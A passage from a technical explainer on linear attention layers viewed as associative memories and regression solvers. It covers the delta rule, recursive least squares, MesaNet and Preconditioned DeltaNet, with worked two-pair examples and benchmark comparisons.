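Training can adjust the effective step size by scaling $W^V$, which scales all values, but the right step size shrinks as the text gets longer. If unit keys are spread evenly over all $d$ directions, then $C_t$ is $t/d$ times the identity, and the additive memory is $t/d$ times the least-squares solution. With 128-entry keys, the memory is the right size at token 128 and twice the right size at token 256. After that, its squared loss is higher than that of an empty memory. A smaller fixed step delays this but does not prevent it.

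### Why this is not online regression

The recurrence $W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ handles one pair at a time and then discards it, so it looks like online gradient descent, which takes a step on each pair as it arrives. Online gradient descent on the squared loss is a different update:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta \, (v_t - W_{t-1} k_t) \, k_t^\top$$

The delta rule, discussed in a later section, writes the difference between the new value and what the memory currently returns for that key. The additive update writes $v_t$, which is the difference between the new value and what an empty memory would return.

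Sun and colleagues distinguish between adding a gradient step to the previous memory and computing the gradient at that memory. Online gradient descent uses $W_{t-1}$ for both. Linear attention also adds each step to $W_{t-1}$, but it computes every gradient at $W_0 = 0$. Its updates over a thousand tokens therefore add up to one large gradient step from $W_0$, whereas online descent takes a thousand successive steps.

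The second token of the example shows the difference. After the first write, the memory is (1, 0), which returns 0.6 for the key (0.6, 0.8). The target value is 2, so an online learner with a step size of 1 writes only the missing 1.4. Linear attention writes the full 2, so the memory then returns 2.6, which is 0.6 too high.

Three signs distinguish the two updates without any look at the formulas:

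- **Order.** Linear attention ends at (2.2, 1.6) whichever pair comes first. The online learner ends at (1.84, 1.12) in the original order and at (1, 1.6) in reverse.
- **Repetition.** If an empty memory receives the pair (1, 0) → 1 once, twice and three times, linear attention returns 1, 2 and 3 for that key. After two writes its error is as large as if it had stored nothing. The online learner returns 1 each time, because after the first write no error remains. For a unit key, *SWGDN* notes, a step of size $\beta$ multiplies the error on the current pair by $1 - \beta$.
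- **A perfect memory.** If the memory already holds (1, 1.75), both errors are zero and the online learner leaves it alone. Linear attention adds (2.2, 1.6) to it all the same.

The doubling follows from the batch description. A pair that occurs twice counts twice in the total loss, so it contributes twice to the gradient at zero. Least squares also counts the pair twice, but the key also appears twice in the key matrix, and dividing by that matrix cancels the repetition.

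The two descriptions give different results when the starting matrix $W_0$ is not zero. Gradient steps on the inner-product loss give $W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$, while a batch step on the squared loss gives $W_0 + \sum_i (v_i - W_0 k_i) k_i^\top$. The results differ by $W_0 C_t$, where $C_t = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$. A linear attention layer that also started at $W_0$ could still perform the batch step, because $v_i - W_0 k_i$ is a linear function of the token's vector and training can build the correction into $W^V$. Training cannot build in the correction for $v_i - W_{i-1} k_i$, because $W_{i-1}$ changes with the text.

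Papers often fail to distinguish batch from online gradient descent here. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, summarise the theorem of Sun and colleagues as saying that a linear inner model initialised at zero gives linear attention. The theorem also requires batch gradient descent, and fails without it unless the errors are used in place of the values. *Vision-TTT* (2026) gives the two cases separate theorems, one showing that batch descent produces linear attention and the other that online descent produces linear attention with "adapted" values. *Depth Memory* (2026) also makes the distinction correctly, reserving "one online gradient step" per token for layers that use the delta rule.

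Linear attention is online in two narrower senses. It performs online gradient descent on the inner-product loss, and it computes the batch step on the squared loss exactly without storing the pairs.

Sun and colleagues measured how much a trained model improves when it moves away from the batch step. They used language models with 125 million parameters and texts of 2,048 tokens, and compared perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token (lower is better). Linear attention without a denominator or feature map reached 15.23, as did a test-time training layer set up to match it. Giving the memory a learned starting matrix and adding normalization and a bypass connection to the inner model lowered perplexity to 14.05. Recomputing the gradient every 16 tokens, instead of using the starting matrix throughout, lowered it to 12.35, the largest gain from any change they made. The inner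 model was no longer purely linear by that stage, so the 1.70-point drop does not measure the effect on the bare layer, but it suggests that measuring errors against an up-to-date memory helps considerably.

### The missing inverse

Wang and colleagues also derive linear attention from the least-squares solution $W^*$, which is the outer-product memory times $C_t^{-1}$. Assuming that $C_t$ is the identity leaves only the outer-product memory. They call this assumption crude but hardware-efficient, because it avoids inverting a matrix at every token.

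The size of the resulting error is easier to see with that relation turned round:

$$\sum_i v_i k_i^\top = W^* C_t$$

Linear attention holds the least-squares solution multiplied by the key matrix $C_t$. (When the keys do not cover every direction, many solutions fit equally well, and this remains true for the smallest of them.) Because $C_t$ is symmetric, it scales space along a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, by factors called eigenvalues. In the example, one eigenvector points along the sum of the two keys and has eigenvalue 1.6, and the other points along their difference and has eigenvalue 0.4. The linear attention row is therefore 1.6 times as long as the least-squares row in the direction the keys share, but only 0.4 times as long in the direction that tells them apart.

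This is why the two answers, 2.2 and 2.6, are proportionally closer together than the stored values, 1 and 2. Changing the step size cannot fix this, because gradient descent applies the same step size to both directions, while the shared direction needs 0.625 and the distinguishing direction needs 2.5. In a real text, a component common to most keys has the same effect on a larger scale. It appears in $C_t$ once for every token, so its eigenvalue grows with the length of the text, and the values stored along it outweigh the rest.

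Describing linear attention as one batch gradient step is equivalent to describing it as least squares without the inverse. For each row of $W$, the matrix of second derivatives of the squared loss is $C_t$. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of that matrix before taking a step, and it reaches the minimum of a quadratic loss in one step. Wang and colleagues accordingly place linear attention and least squares at two extremes. Both take one batch step, but linear attention makes no correction for the shape of the loss, while least squares corrects for it perfectly.

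Replacing $C_t$ with the identity also has an exact meaning as an optimisation problem. Summed over all pairs, the third term of the squared loss is $\frac{1}{2} \sum_i |W k_i|^2$, which equals half the trace of $W C_t W^\top$. With the identity in place of $C_t$, it becomes $\frac{1}{2} |W|^2$, half the sum of the squared entries of $W$. The loss is then

$$- \sum_i v_i^\top W k_i + \tfrac{1}{2} |W|^2$$

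and its minimum is exactly $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$. So the additive memory does solve a problem perfectly, one that penalises large weights instead of large predictions.

Ridge regression connects the two problems. It adds $\lambda$ times the identity to $C_t$ before inverting, and as $\lambda$ grows, the identity term dominates. With $\lambda = 100$, the ridge solution for the example, multiplied by 100 to undo the shrinkage, is (2.16, 1.58). Apart from its scale, linear attention is the limit of ridge regression as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

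In the first of two tests of the effect of the missing inverse, Wang and colleagues used no trained parameters. They generated 256 keys, each with 64 entries, from a random process with correlated noise. Each key's value was the next key, scaled to length one, and they used several layers to predict one step ahead. Linear attention did worst, even with its output normalized. Least squares had a different problem. The process slowed down a quarter of the way through, but the unweighted fit gave earlier pairs as much weight as later ones.

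In the second test they trained one-layer models with 64-entry keys to recall paired tokens. With 64 different pairs, linear attention solved the task at every text length. With 128 pairs it no longer did, while exact least squares still succeeded. They attribute the failure to the fact that 128 orthogonal keys cannot fit into 64 dimensions. That can't be the whole reason, because least squares cannot reproduce 128 arbitrary vectors from 64-entry keys either, and the test only requires a model to pick the right token. The limits that Barnfield and colleagues proved for best-match recall fit the result better. For 64-entry keys, they give a capacity of about 109 pairs for an outer-product memory and at most about 350 for any matrix, and 128 lies between the two. The comparison is rough, since those limits assume random vectors and large dimensions.

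### When linear attention equals least squares

The additive memory is $W^* C_t$, so it equals $W^*$ whenever multiplying $W^*$ by $C_t$ leaves it unchanged. Wang and colleagues write that linear attention is an optimal linear memory "only when" there are at most $d$ keys and these are orthonormal (mutually orthogonal and of length one). That condition is sufficient but, in general, stronger than necessary.

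To find the exact condition, place the keys and values side by side in matrices $K$ and $V$, so that the additive memory is $V K^\top$ and $C = K K^\top$. If $C$ is invertible, the two memories are equal when $V K^\top = V K^\top C^{-1}$, or, after multiplying by $C$, when

$$V K^\top (C - I) = 0$$

For this to hold whatever the values are, $K^\top (C - I)$ must be zero. Multiplying by $K$ on the left gives $C(C - I) = 0$, and since $C$ is invertible, $C = I$. If the keys don't span the whole space, the same argument applies within their span. The general condition is that every eigenvalue of $C$ is 0 or 1.

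Orthonormal keys satisfy this condition, and so do some sets with more keys than dimensions. For example, three keys in two dimensions, spaced 120 degrees apart and each of length $\sqrt{2/3}$, have outer products that add up to the identity, even though no two of the keys are orthogonal (each pair has a dot product of −1/3). With the values 1, 2 and 3, linear attention returns −1, 0 and 1, and no linear memory has a lower squared loss. Because the three keys sum to zero, the outputs of any linear memory must also sum to zero, and −1, 0 and 1 are the closest such numbers to 1, 2 and 3.

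The "only when" is correct if all keys have length one, as they do in many current layers. For a unit key $k_j$,

$$k_j^\top C \, k_j = 1 + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i^\top k_j)^2$$

If $C$ leaves $k_j$ unchanged, the left side is 1, so every overlap is zero. A layer with unit keys can therefore match least squares for arbitrary values only during the first $d$ tokens, and only if each new key is orthogonal to all earlier ones. After that, the eigenvalues of $C_t$ sum to more than $d$, so at least one exceeds 1.

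The two methods can still agree by accident for particular values. The keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1) with values 1, 2 and −2 give (1, 0) under both, because the two conflicting values cancel in the sum and average to zero in the fit. And if all the eigenvalues are equal but not 1, linear attention differs from the fit only in scale, which later parts of the network may be able to correct. In practice, then, the spread of the eigenvalues matters more than their distance from 1.

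### Regressor or correlation memory?

Wang and colleagues class linear attention among layers that perform regression at test time, with good reason. Unless the memory is zero, it lies in the direction of steepest descent of the squared loss from an empty memory, so with suitable scaling it always fits the stored pairs better than an empty memory does. When the keys are evenly spread, it is the least-squares solution up to scale, and training can shape the keys. Comparing the update with regression also shows that its defect is exactly one missing matrix, which can be computed from the recorded keys. Wang and colleagues trace the treatment of linear associative memories as linear regression back to Teuvo Kohonen's 1989 textbook.

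One argument for calling the layer merely a correlation memory is that each entry of its matrix is a sum of products of one value entry and one key entry, which is a correlation without the usual centring and scaling. The layer also never compares a prediction with a value.

Losses other than the squared loss can also produce the linear attention memory in a single step from zero. If the values are all 1 or −1, logistic regression can fit them, with loss $\ln(1 + e^{-v W k})$ for each pair. The gradient of this loss at $W = 0$ is $-\frac{1}{2} v k^\top$, so one batch step of size 2 gives the same memory. The two methods first differ at the second step, which linear attention never takes. Calling the layer a least-squares regressor therefore assumes a loss that its computation does not specify.

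Experiments by Liu and colleagues are relevant to this dispute, though less directly than their conclusions suggest. They studied test-time training layers whose memory is a small nonlinear network, and retrained them from scratch with gradient ascent instead of descent, so every update increased the inner loss. The language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and the image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%. They conclude that such layers do not work by memorising key-value pairs.

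Both architectures use an inner-product loss, however. In the bare linear layer, ascent on that loss writes $-v_t k_t^\top$, and a layer that learns the opposite sign for $W^V$ computes the same outputs as before. The sign of this loss is therefore a convention, and reversing it cannot test whether stored values are retrievable. The experiment would be more informative with the delta rule, where ascent would multiply the error on the current pair by $1 + \beta$ instead of $1 - \beta$, and no change of sign in the values would undo that.

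Liu and colleagues also ran extra inner gradient steps in trained models, which lowered the inner loss but worsened task performance. They attribute this to the mismatch with training. In the bare layer, such a mismatch could arise because a second step on the inner-product loss doubles the memory, and the rest of the network was not trained to use a doubled memory. A lower inner loss therefore does not indicate a better model, at least for losses of this kind.

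Reducing the language model's layer to plain linear attention raised perplexity only from 16.43 to 16.80. By contrast, Sun and colleagues gained 1.70 points by updating the gradient more often. The choice of loss probably explains much of the difference. With their squared loss, computing the gradient at a more recent memory gave different errors and therefore different writes. With an inner-product loss and a linear memory, the gradient doesn't depend on the memory's current state, so recomputing it has no effect.

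"Correlation memory" is the safer name when interpreting a trained layer, because it does not imply that a readout estimates the stored value. The regression is still a useful reference for anyone who has recorded the keys, since they can multiply the memory by $C_t^{-1}$ to find what a fitted model would have returned. In the example, that is 1 for the first key, while the next layer receives 2.2.

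## Layers whose updates correct an error

Linear attention writes every value in full, whatever the memory already returns for its key. Several newer layers read the memory first and write only the difference between the new value and the one returned. These layers perform online regression on the squared loss. They vary in how close each write brings the memory to the least-squares solution, and in how much computation that takes.

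### The delta rule

The delta rule is the online, or stochastic, gradient descent of the previous section, with a step size $\beta_t$ that can change from token to token. The squared loss on the newest pair has the gradient $-(v_t - W_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$ at the current memory, so one step gives

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + (v_t - W_{t-1} k_t) \, (\beta_t k_t)^\top$$

Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published the rule in 1960, and signal-processing engineers call it least mean squares. Schlag and colleagues built it into a linear transformer in 2021, in a layer now called DeltaNet. They argued that once a text has more tokens than the keys have dimensions, a memory must lose some associations to keep others, and a layer that only adds to its memory cannot remove them selectively. In DeltaNet, the slow weights compute the write strength $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token.

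Collecting the terms that contain the old memory gives a second form of the same update:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} E_t + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad E_t = I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$$

The first term erases and the second writes. If the key has length one and $\beta_t = 1$, the first term removes everything stored along the key and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. In the two-pair example, the memory after the first token is (1, 0). Erasing along the key (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.64, −0.48), which returns 0 for that key. Writing the value 2 then adds (1.2, 1.6), giving (1.84, 1.12). This memory returns 2 for the newest key, but 1.84 for the older one, whose value is 1.

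The answer for the older key changed by 0.84, which is the error of 1.4 on the new pair times the overlap of 0.6. Linear attention would have added 1.2. Under the delta rule, writing a pair that the memory already predicts well has little effect on the answers for other pairs. If the text kept alternating between the two pairs, the error on the older key after each round would shrink from 0.84 to 0.30 to 0.11 and so on, and the memory would approach the least-squares row (1, 1.75).

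DeltaNet's memory is still a sum with one outer product per token. In 2024 Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, wrote it as

$$W_t = \sum_{i \le t} u_i k_i^\top, \qquad u_i = \beta_i \, (v_i - W_{i-1} k_i)$$

This is linear attention with each value replaced by a scaled error. In the example, $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 1.4$, so the answer for the older key is $1 + 1.4 \cdot 0.6 = 1.84$. The erase-and-write form splits the same answer by the original values, as $0.64 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 2$. Here the coefficients are the weights of each token's own value in the output. The first value's weight is 0.64 because the later write erased 36% of its contribution to this answer.

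The delta rule needs one more matrix-vector multiplication per token than linear attention, so the work still grows in proportion to the length of the text. For some years training was slow, because each error depends on all earlier writes and the original program had to process tokens one at a time. Yang and colleagues sped it up by solving a small triangular system to compute the errors for a whole chunk of tokens together. Their DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, reached lower perplexity than both Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, and a version of linear attention with a learned decay.

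### Choosing the step size

Each update multiplies the error on the current pair by $1 - \beta_t |k_t|^2$. If $\beta_t |k_t|^2$ exceeds 2, the error grows every time the pair occurs. With key (2, 0), value 1 and $\beta = 1$, the factor is −3, and successive errors are 1, −3 and 9. DeltaNet avoids this by scaling its keys to length one.

Another remedy is to set $\beta_t = 1/|k_t|^2$, which makes the factor zero and fits the newest pair exactly, whatever the key's length. Engineers call this normalized least mean squares. Wang and colleagues derive it by finding the matrix nearest to $W_{t-1}$ that returns $v_t$ for $k_t$. The keys in the example have length one, so this is the delta rule with $\beta = 1$, and (1.84, 1.12) is the closest row to (1, 0) that returns 2 for the newest key.

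An exact fit is undesirable when values are noisy. If one key arrives with value 1 and later with value 3, normalized least mean squares returns 3, while least squares returns the average, 2. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Longhorn*, start from a softer requirement. Their layer chooses the matrix that minimises

$$|W - W_{t-1}|^2 + \delta_t \, |v_t - W k_t|^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the memory, and the second penalises the error that remains after the update. Setting the derivative to zero gives the delta rule again, with the step size

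$$\beta_t = \frac{\delta_t}{1 + \delta_t |k_t|^2}$$

The update multiplies the error on the current pair by $1/(1 + \delta_t |k_t|^2)$. This factor lies between 0 and 1 for every key length and every positive $\delta_t$, so the update can't overshoot. As $\delta_t$ grows, the update approaches normalized least mean squares. With $\delta_t = 1$, the example ends at (1.01, 0.68), which returns only 1.15 for the newest key.

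Liu and colleagues trained a version of Longhorn that replaces the matrix $k_t k_t^\top$ in the erasing term with its diagonal so that it can process tokens in parallel. Each column of the memory then shrinks by its own factor, which depends on the square of one key entry, and the layer no longer computes what the memory returns for the key. If a text repeats the pair (0.6, 0.8) → 2 indefinitely, the exact update settles on the answer 2, but the diagonal version settles on 4 for any step size, because each nonzero entry of the key ends up contributing the full value. The trained layer is therefore closer to linear attention with a decay derived from the key than to online regression.

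With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Longhorn still averaged 52.35% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.25% for Mamba, and it reached the same perplexity as Mamba with a little over half the training data. These results support the design but are weak evidence that error correction helps.

### Recursive least squares

The delta rule disturbs older pairs because it writes along the new key, and older keys overlap with that direction. Recursive least squares writes the same error along a different direction. Let $B_t = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ be the linear attention memory, and let $P_t = (C_t + \lambda I)^{-1}$ be the inverse of the key matrix with a small ridge term. The least-squares memory is $W_t = B_t P_t$. Before the new pair arrives,

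$$B_{t-1} = W_{t-1} (C_{t-1} + \lambda I) = W_{t-1} (P_t^{-1} - k_t k_t^\top)$$

Adding $v_t k_t^\top$ to both sides and multiplying by $P_t$ gives

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + (v_t - W_{t-1} k_t) \, (P_t k_t)^\top$$

This update differs from the delta rule only in using $P_t k_t$ instead of $\beta_t k_t$ as the direction of the write. In the example, with $\lambda$ close to zero, this direction is (0, 1.25) for the second token. Its dot product is 1 with the newest key and 0 with the older key. Writing the missing 1.4 along this direction changes the memory from (1, 0) to (1, 1.75), which gives the correct answer for both keys.

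Inverting a $d \times d$ matrix from scratch at every token would take on the order of $d^3$ multiplications. The Sherman–Morrison identity avoids this. When a matrix changes by one outer product, so does its inverse:

$$P_t = P_{t-1} - \frac{P_{t-1} k_t k_t^\top P_{t-1}}{1 + k_t^\top P_{t-1} k_t}$$

This takes on the order of $d^2$ multiplications, like the rest of the layer. The layer must also store $P_t$, which doubles its state to 32,768 numbers for 128-entry keys and values.

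Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026), in *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, use the same algebra to prove that linear attention and DeltaNet become identical once each receives the exact correction $P_t$, which linear attention can apply to the query when it reads and DeltaNet can apply to the key when it writes. Without the correction, the two differ considerably. Tumma and colleagues prove that DeltaNet comes closer than linear attention to the least-squares output once the text is longer than $d$ tokens, provided that the keys are random unit vectors and a fixed linear map produces the values from the keys.

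Their calculation also gives the size of the gap. For $d = 128$, $\beta = 1$ and a text of 256 tokens, the expected squared error of DeltaNet's output is 13% of the error an empty memory would give. For linear attention it is 298%, or 33% if one rescales the output by the best possible constant. Least squares recovers the map exactly. Real texts do not have a fixed noiseless map, so these figures describe the algorithms under ideal conditions.

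### From the mesa layer to MesaNet

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, turned recursive least squares into a trainable attention layer, the mesa layer. They had found evidence that small transformers trained on synthetic sequences learn to fit a linear model to their context by gradient steps, which they call mesa-optimization. A single mesa layer computes the least-squares solution, which a stack of linear attention layers in their construction approaches only as the number of layers grows without limit. This adds two vector-matrix products and two vector-vector products per token and head.

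The layer trains slowly because each inverse depends on the previous one in a way that prevents software from processing many tokens at once. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that even a model with 400 million parameters trained about ten times more slowly, and that its perplexity was about 3.2 points (23%) higher. The paper attributes the higher perplexity to the lack of forget gates. Adding them makes the recursion numerically unstable, because decay shrinks the ridge term along with the old keys.

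MesaNet drops the running inverse. It keeps $B_t$ and $C_t$ as two running sums, both with decay, and solves a linear system for each query:

$$(C_t + \Lambda) \, q_t^* = q_t, \qquad y_t = B_t \, q_t^*$$

where $\Lambda$ is a learned diagonal ridge term. The correction thus acts on the query. In the two-pair example without a ridge, the query (1, 0) becomes (1, −0.75), the query that reads the first value without crosstalk. MesaNet can find it because $C_t$ records how the keys overlap.

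The solver is the conjugate gradient method. It starts from a trial vector, multiplies it by $C_t + \Lambda$, compares the result with the query and adjusts the vector to reduce the difference. It picks each new direction so that the step does not undo the progress of earlier ones, and in exact arithmetic it finishes within $d$ steps. When the solver starts from the uncorrected query, the example's answer for the first key goes from 2.2 to 1.05 after one step and to 1 after two. With no solver steps, MesaNet is gated linear attention.

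Each solver step has the form of a linear attention readout that uses the keys as values too, so existing parallel software can run it. The number of arithmetic operations is roughly that of gated linear attention multiplied by the number of steps, and von Oswald and colleagues trained with 30 steps. After training, stopping the solver once its error was small cut the average to about nine steps without loss of quality. The extra operations add less time than their number suggests, because during text generation hardware spends most of its time moving the matrices rather than multiplying them. MesaNet generated text about as fast as other linear attention models.

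Heads differed widely in how much computation it took to solve their systems. In every layer, one or two heads had a system with a large condition number (the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest), which grew as the text got longer. For the other heads it stayed fairly low. If the condition number is 1, the matrix is a multiple of the identity, and solving the system only rescales the output. Most of the difference between MesaNet and gated linear attention therefore probably comes from a few heads per layer.

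### A diagonal correction

Preconditioned DeltaNet, by Tumma and colleagues, is a compromise that needs less memory and computation. It keeps only the diagonal of the key matrix, which is a running sum of the square of each key entry. This adds 128 numbers to the state of a head with 128-entry keys. Before each write, the layer shrinks the key entries that have so far been large relative to the others. It still uses the original key for reading.

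How well the shortcut works depends on the coordinate axes. In the two-pair example it can reproduce recursive least squares exactly, because the first key lies along an axis and so leaves the key matrix diagonal. With the pairs in reverse order, the raw form of the correction ends at (1.05, 1.60) instead of (1, 1.75). Tumma and colleagues found that the eigenvectors of the key matrix lay fairly close to the axes, which favours the shortcut, but they show this only for one arbitrarily chosen layer of a trained DeltaNet with 340 million parameters.

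The raw sums of squares vary enormously and made training harder, so the layer compresses the correction factors into the range from 2/3 to 3/2. This gives up much of the correction. Suppose the memory is (1, 0), which correctly returns 1 for an older key (1, 0), and the next write must make the key (0.6, 0.8) return exactly 2. After a delta rule update, the older key returns 1.84. Using factors of 2/3 for the first coordinate and 3/2 for the second lowers this to 1.47, which is still well above 1.

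Adding preconditioning to Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention slowed training by about 10%, and the preconditioned Gated DeltaNet trained more than 20% faster than MesaNet. Tumma and colleagues also report that training was unstable when they ran MesaNet themselves. They suspect the cause is how MesaNet computes gradients, which assumes that its solver has fully converged.

### A stream that changes

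An exact solution helps only if the regression is the right one. It was the wrong one in the streaming test by Wang and colleagues, where untrained layers predicted the next key. For the first 64 of the 256 steps, each key was 0.9 times the previous one plus noise. After that the factor was 0.999, so the keys changed direction more slowly and became easier to predict.

Softmax attention and a generalisation of it that fits a separate linear model around each query both adapted quickly to the change. The generalisation also performed better on the first, fast-changing stretch. Both methods weight the stored pairs by their similarity to the query, and keys from before the change were so unlike the later ones that they had little effect. Recursive least squares and linear attention did not adapt, because both kept giving the first 64 pairs full weight.

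The change affected both the map and its predictability. With a factor of 0.999, the keys typically become more than five times as long by the end of the stream, while the values keep length one, so the best linear map shrinks. A fit to all pairs so far is a compromise between maps that were right at different times.

Wang and colleagues did not run the delta rule in this test. They note that its single steps favour recent pairs, which should have helped. But a fixed step size of 1 would probably have failed, because the squared length of the keys typically passes 2 during the second stretch and the errors would then grow. The normalized step would have avoided that problem.

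### Did better regression make better language models?

It did, though the gains were small on most measures. The best-controlled comparison is by von Oswald and colleagues, who trained different layers in the same architecture on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order and tuned the learning rate for each. The recall scores are average accuracies on six tasks that require finding information in the given text.

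| Layer | Correction | Perplexity, 1B parameters | Recall, 400M | Recall, 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gated linear attention | none | 10.99 | 36.50% | 39.64% |
| DeltaNet (no decay) | one gradient step | 11.01 | 35.19% | 40.46% |
| Gated DeltaNet | one gradient step | 10.89 | 35.96% | 39.54% |
| MesaNet | least squares | 10.83 | 39.30% | 41.79% |

MesaNet without solver steps is gated linear attention, so the difference between the first and last rows roughly shows the effect of the whole correction. It lowered perplexity by about 1.5% and raised recall by two to three points. Among the layers with decay, perplexity fell with each improvement in the solution, but Gated DeltaNet had slightly lower recall than gated linear attention at both sizes.

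On common-sense tasks that need only a few words of context, the layers scored about the same, as expected if the memory hardly matters there. Limiting the trained MesaNet to fewer solver steps on every token made its predictions worse, especially late in the text. That fits the regression account, since the linear systems at later tokens need more steps to solve, but predictions may also have worsened because the rest of the network had learned to work with 30 steps.

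Tumma and colleagues compared three error-correcting layers with and without their diagonal correction. They trained the 340-million-parameter models on 15 billion tokens and the 1-billion-parameter models on 50 billion. Each cell shows the score without the correction, then with it.

| Base layer | Wikitext perplexity | Common-sense average | Retrieval average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaNet, 340M | 29.04 → 29.05 | 47.41% → 47.96% | 22.59% → 23.84% |
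| Gated DeltaNet, 340M | 27.08 → 26.86 | 48.86% → 49.96% | 24.77% → 26.17% |
| Kimi Delta Attention, 340M | 26.18 → 25.98 | 49.12% → 49.89% | 25.88% → 26.76% |
| Gated DeltaNet, 1B | 18.05 → 18.01 | 55.44% → 56.38% | 33.87% → 34.99% |
| Kimi Delta Attention, 1B | 17.95 → 17.82 | 55.43% → 56.64% | 34.55% → 34.88% |

Both averages rose in all five comparisons, by between 0.3 and 1.4 points, while perplexity barely changed. The larger Kimi Delta Attention model got worse on two of the five retrieval tasks. All of these models used the same learning rate, so part of the difference could come from how well it suited each version.

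Matching the regression formula more closely did not always improve results. The exact solution divides each write by $1 + k_t^\top P_{t-1} k_t$, but when Tumma and colleagues added similar normalizing factors to their layer, its results got worse. The original mesa layer solved its regression exactly, yet its perplexity was 23% worse because it had no way to forget. In von Oswald and colleagues' comparison at 1 billion parameters, an ordinary softmax transformer scored 52.27% on the recall tasks, so solving the regression closed only about a sixth of the gap between gated linear attention and the transformer.

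## Finding out what a trained layer regresses on what

In every layer described so far, the memory predicts values from keys. The slow weights, not the update rule, determine what the keys and values represent. For example, the keys could encode the current word and the values its grammatical role, or the keys could encode the previous word and the values the current one.

### Reading the pair from the weights

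Write $e_i$ for the vector of token $i$, because $x$ will stand for the input of a regression. Working layers multiply what they read from memory by one more trained matrix, $P$. For the bare layer, substituting the definitions of keys, values and queries gives

$$P W_t q = P W^V \Big( \sum_{i \le t} e_i e_i^\top \Big) (W^K)^\top W^Q e$$

where $e$ is the token that does the reading. The sum in brackets contains everything the layer can use from the context: for any two entries of the token vector, it holds the total of their products over all tokens. The product $P W^V$ selects what the layer predicts, and $(W^K)^\top W^Q$ selects what it predicts from. Layers with different individual matrices but the same two products compute the same function, so these products are the place to look.

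Suppose each token vector consists of an input $x_i$ with its target $y_i$ underneath. The sum then has four blocks:

$$\sum_i e_i e_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} \sum_i x_i x_i^\top & \sum_i x_i y_i^\top \\ \sum_i y_i x_i^\top & \sum_i y_i y_i^\top \end{pmatrix}$$

The lower left block is the associative memory from inputs to targets, and a layer that selects it regresses $y$ on $x$. If $P W^V$ selects the $x$ entries instead, the same update produces the upper left block, which is the key matrix. The layer then regresses the inputs on themselves.

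### A hand-built gradient step

For tokens of this form, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down matrices that make one linear attention layer take one gradient step on the squared loss:

$$W^K = W^Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

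Keys and queries keep only $x$ from each token. The value is $W_0 x_i - y_i$, the prediction of a starting guess $W_0$ minus the target, which is $-y_i$ when $W_0 = 0$. The layer adds its output to the token, so $y_j$ becomes $y_j - \Delta W x_j$. Here $\Delta W$ is the change to $W_0$ from one gradient step of size $\eta$, averaged over $N$ pairs.

In the two-pair example, the tokens are (1, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 2). A third token, (1, 0, 0), is a query containing the first key, with a zero in place of the target. With $W_0 = 0$ and $\eta/N = 0.5$, the layer changes that zero to −1.1, and reversing the sign gives 1.1, the prediction after one gradient step of size 0.5. The layer also changes the targets in the other two tokens from 1 and 2 to −0.1 and 0.7, which are the errors that remain after the step. A second layer with the same matrices fits these errors and moves the prediction to 1.26,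 which matches two steps of ordinary gradient descent.

The second step works only because every token here reads a memory containing all the pairs, including later ones. In a left-to-right language model, the first token could not read the second pair, so its target would change by a different amount. This restriction does not affect a single layer with the query at the end.

### What training found

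Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training arrives at such matrices. They trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten input-output pairs generated by a new random linear map. Each input had ten entries drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step with the best step size. After a correction for scale, its two weight products visibly matched the construction, and averaging the trained and constructed weights produced a layer with the same loss. On inputs from a wider range than in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse to the same degree. This last test is the most informative, because two different algorithms can easily give the same results on the data that both were tuned for.

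Three papers from 2023 proved that one gradient step is the best that such a layer can do. They are now part of the history of the subject, and their assumptions are narrow: a single layer, artificial data, and normally distributed inputs. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, assumed that the inputs have a covariance matrix $\Lambda$, the same in every context, and that an unknown linear map, drawn afresh for each context from a standard normal distribution, produces the targets without noise. For contexts of $n$ pairs, the layer with the lowest possible loss predicts

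$$\hat{y} = \Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i^\top \Big) \, \Gamma^{-1} x, \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{n}\Big) \Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{n} I$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances of the input's entries. This is one preconditioned gradient step, meaning that a matrix, here $\Gamma^{-1}$, multiplies the gradient before the step. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, derived the same solution and also proved that training reaches it from a suitable starting point, if gradient descent takes infinitely small steps.

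Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) allowed noisy targets in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. If the input entries are independent with variance 1, the optimum is one plain gradient step. If the inputs have covariance $\Lambda$ and the random maps have covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$, the optimum is one gradient step preconditioned by exactly $\Lambda^{-1}$ times a constant.

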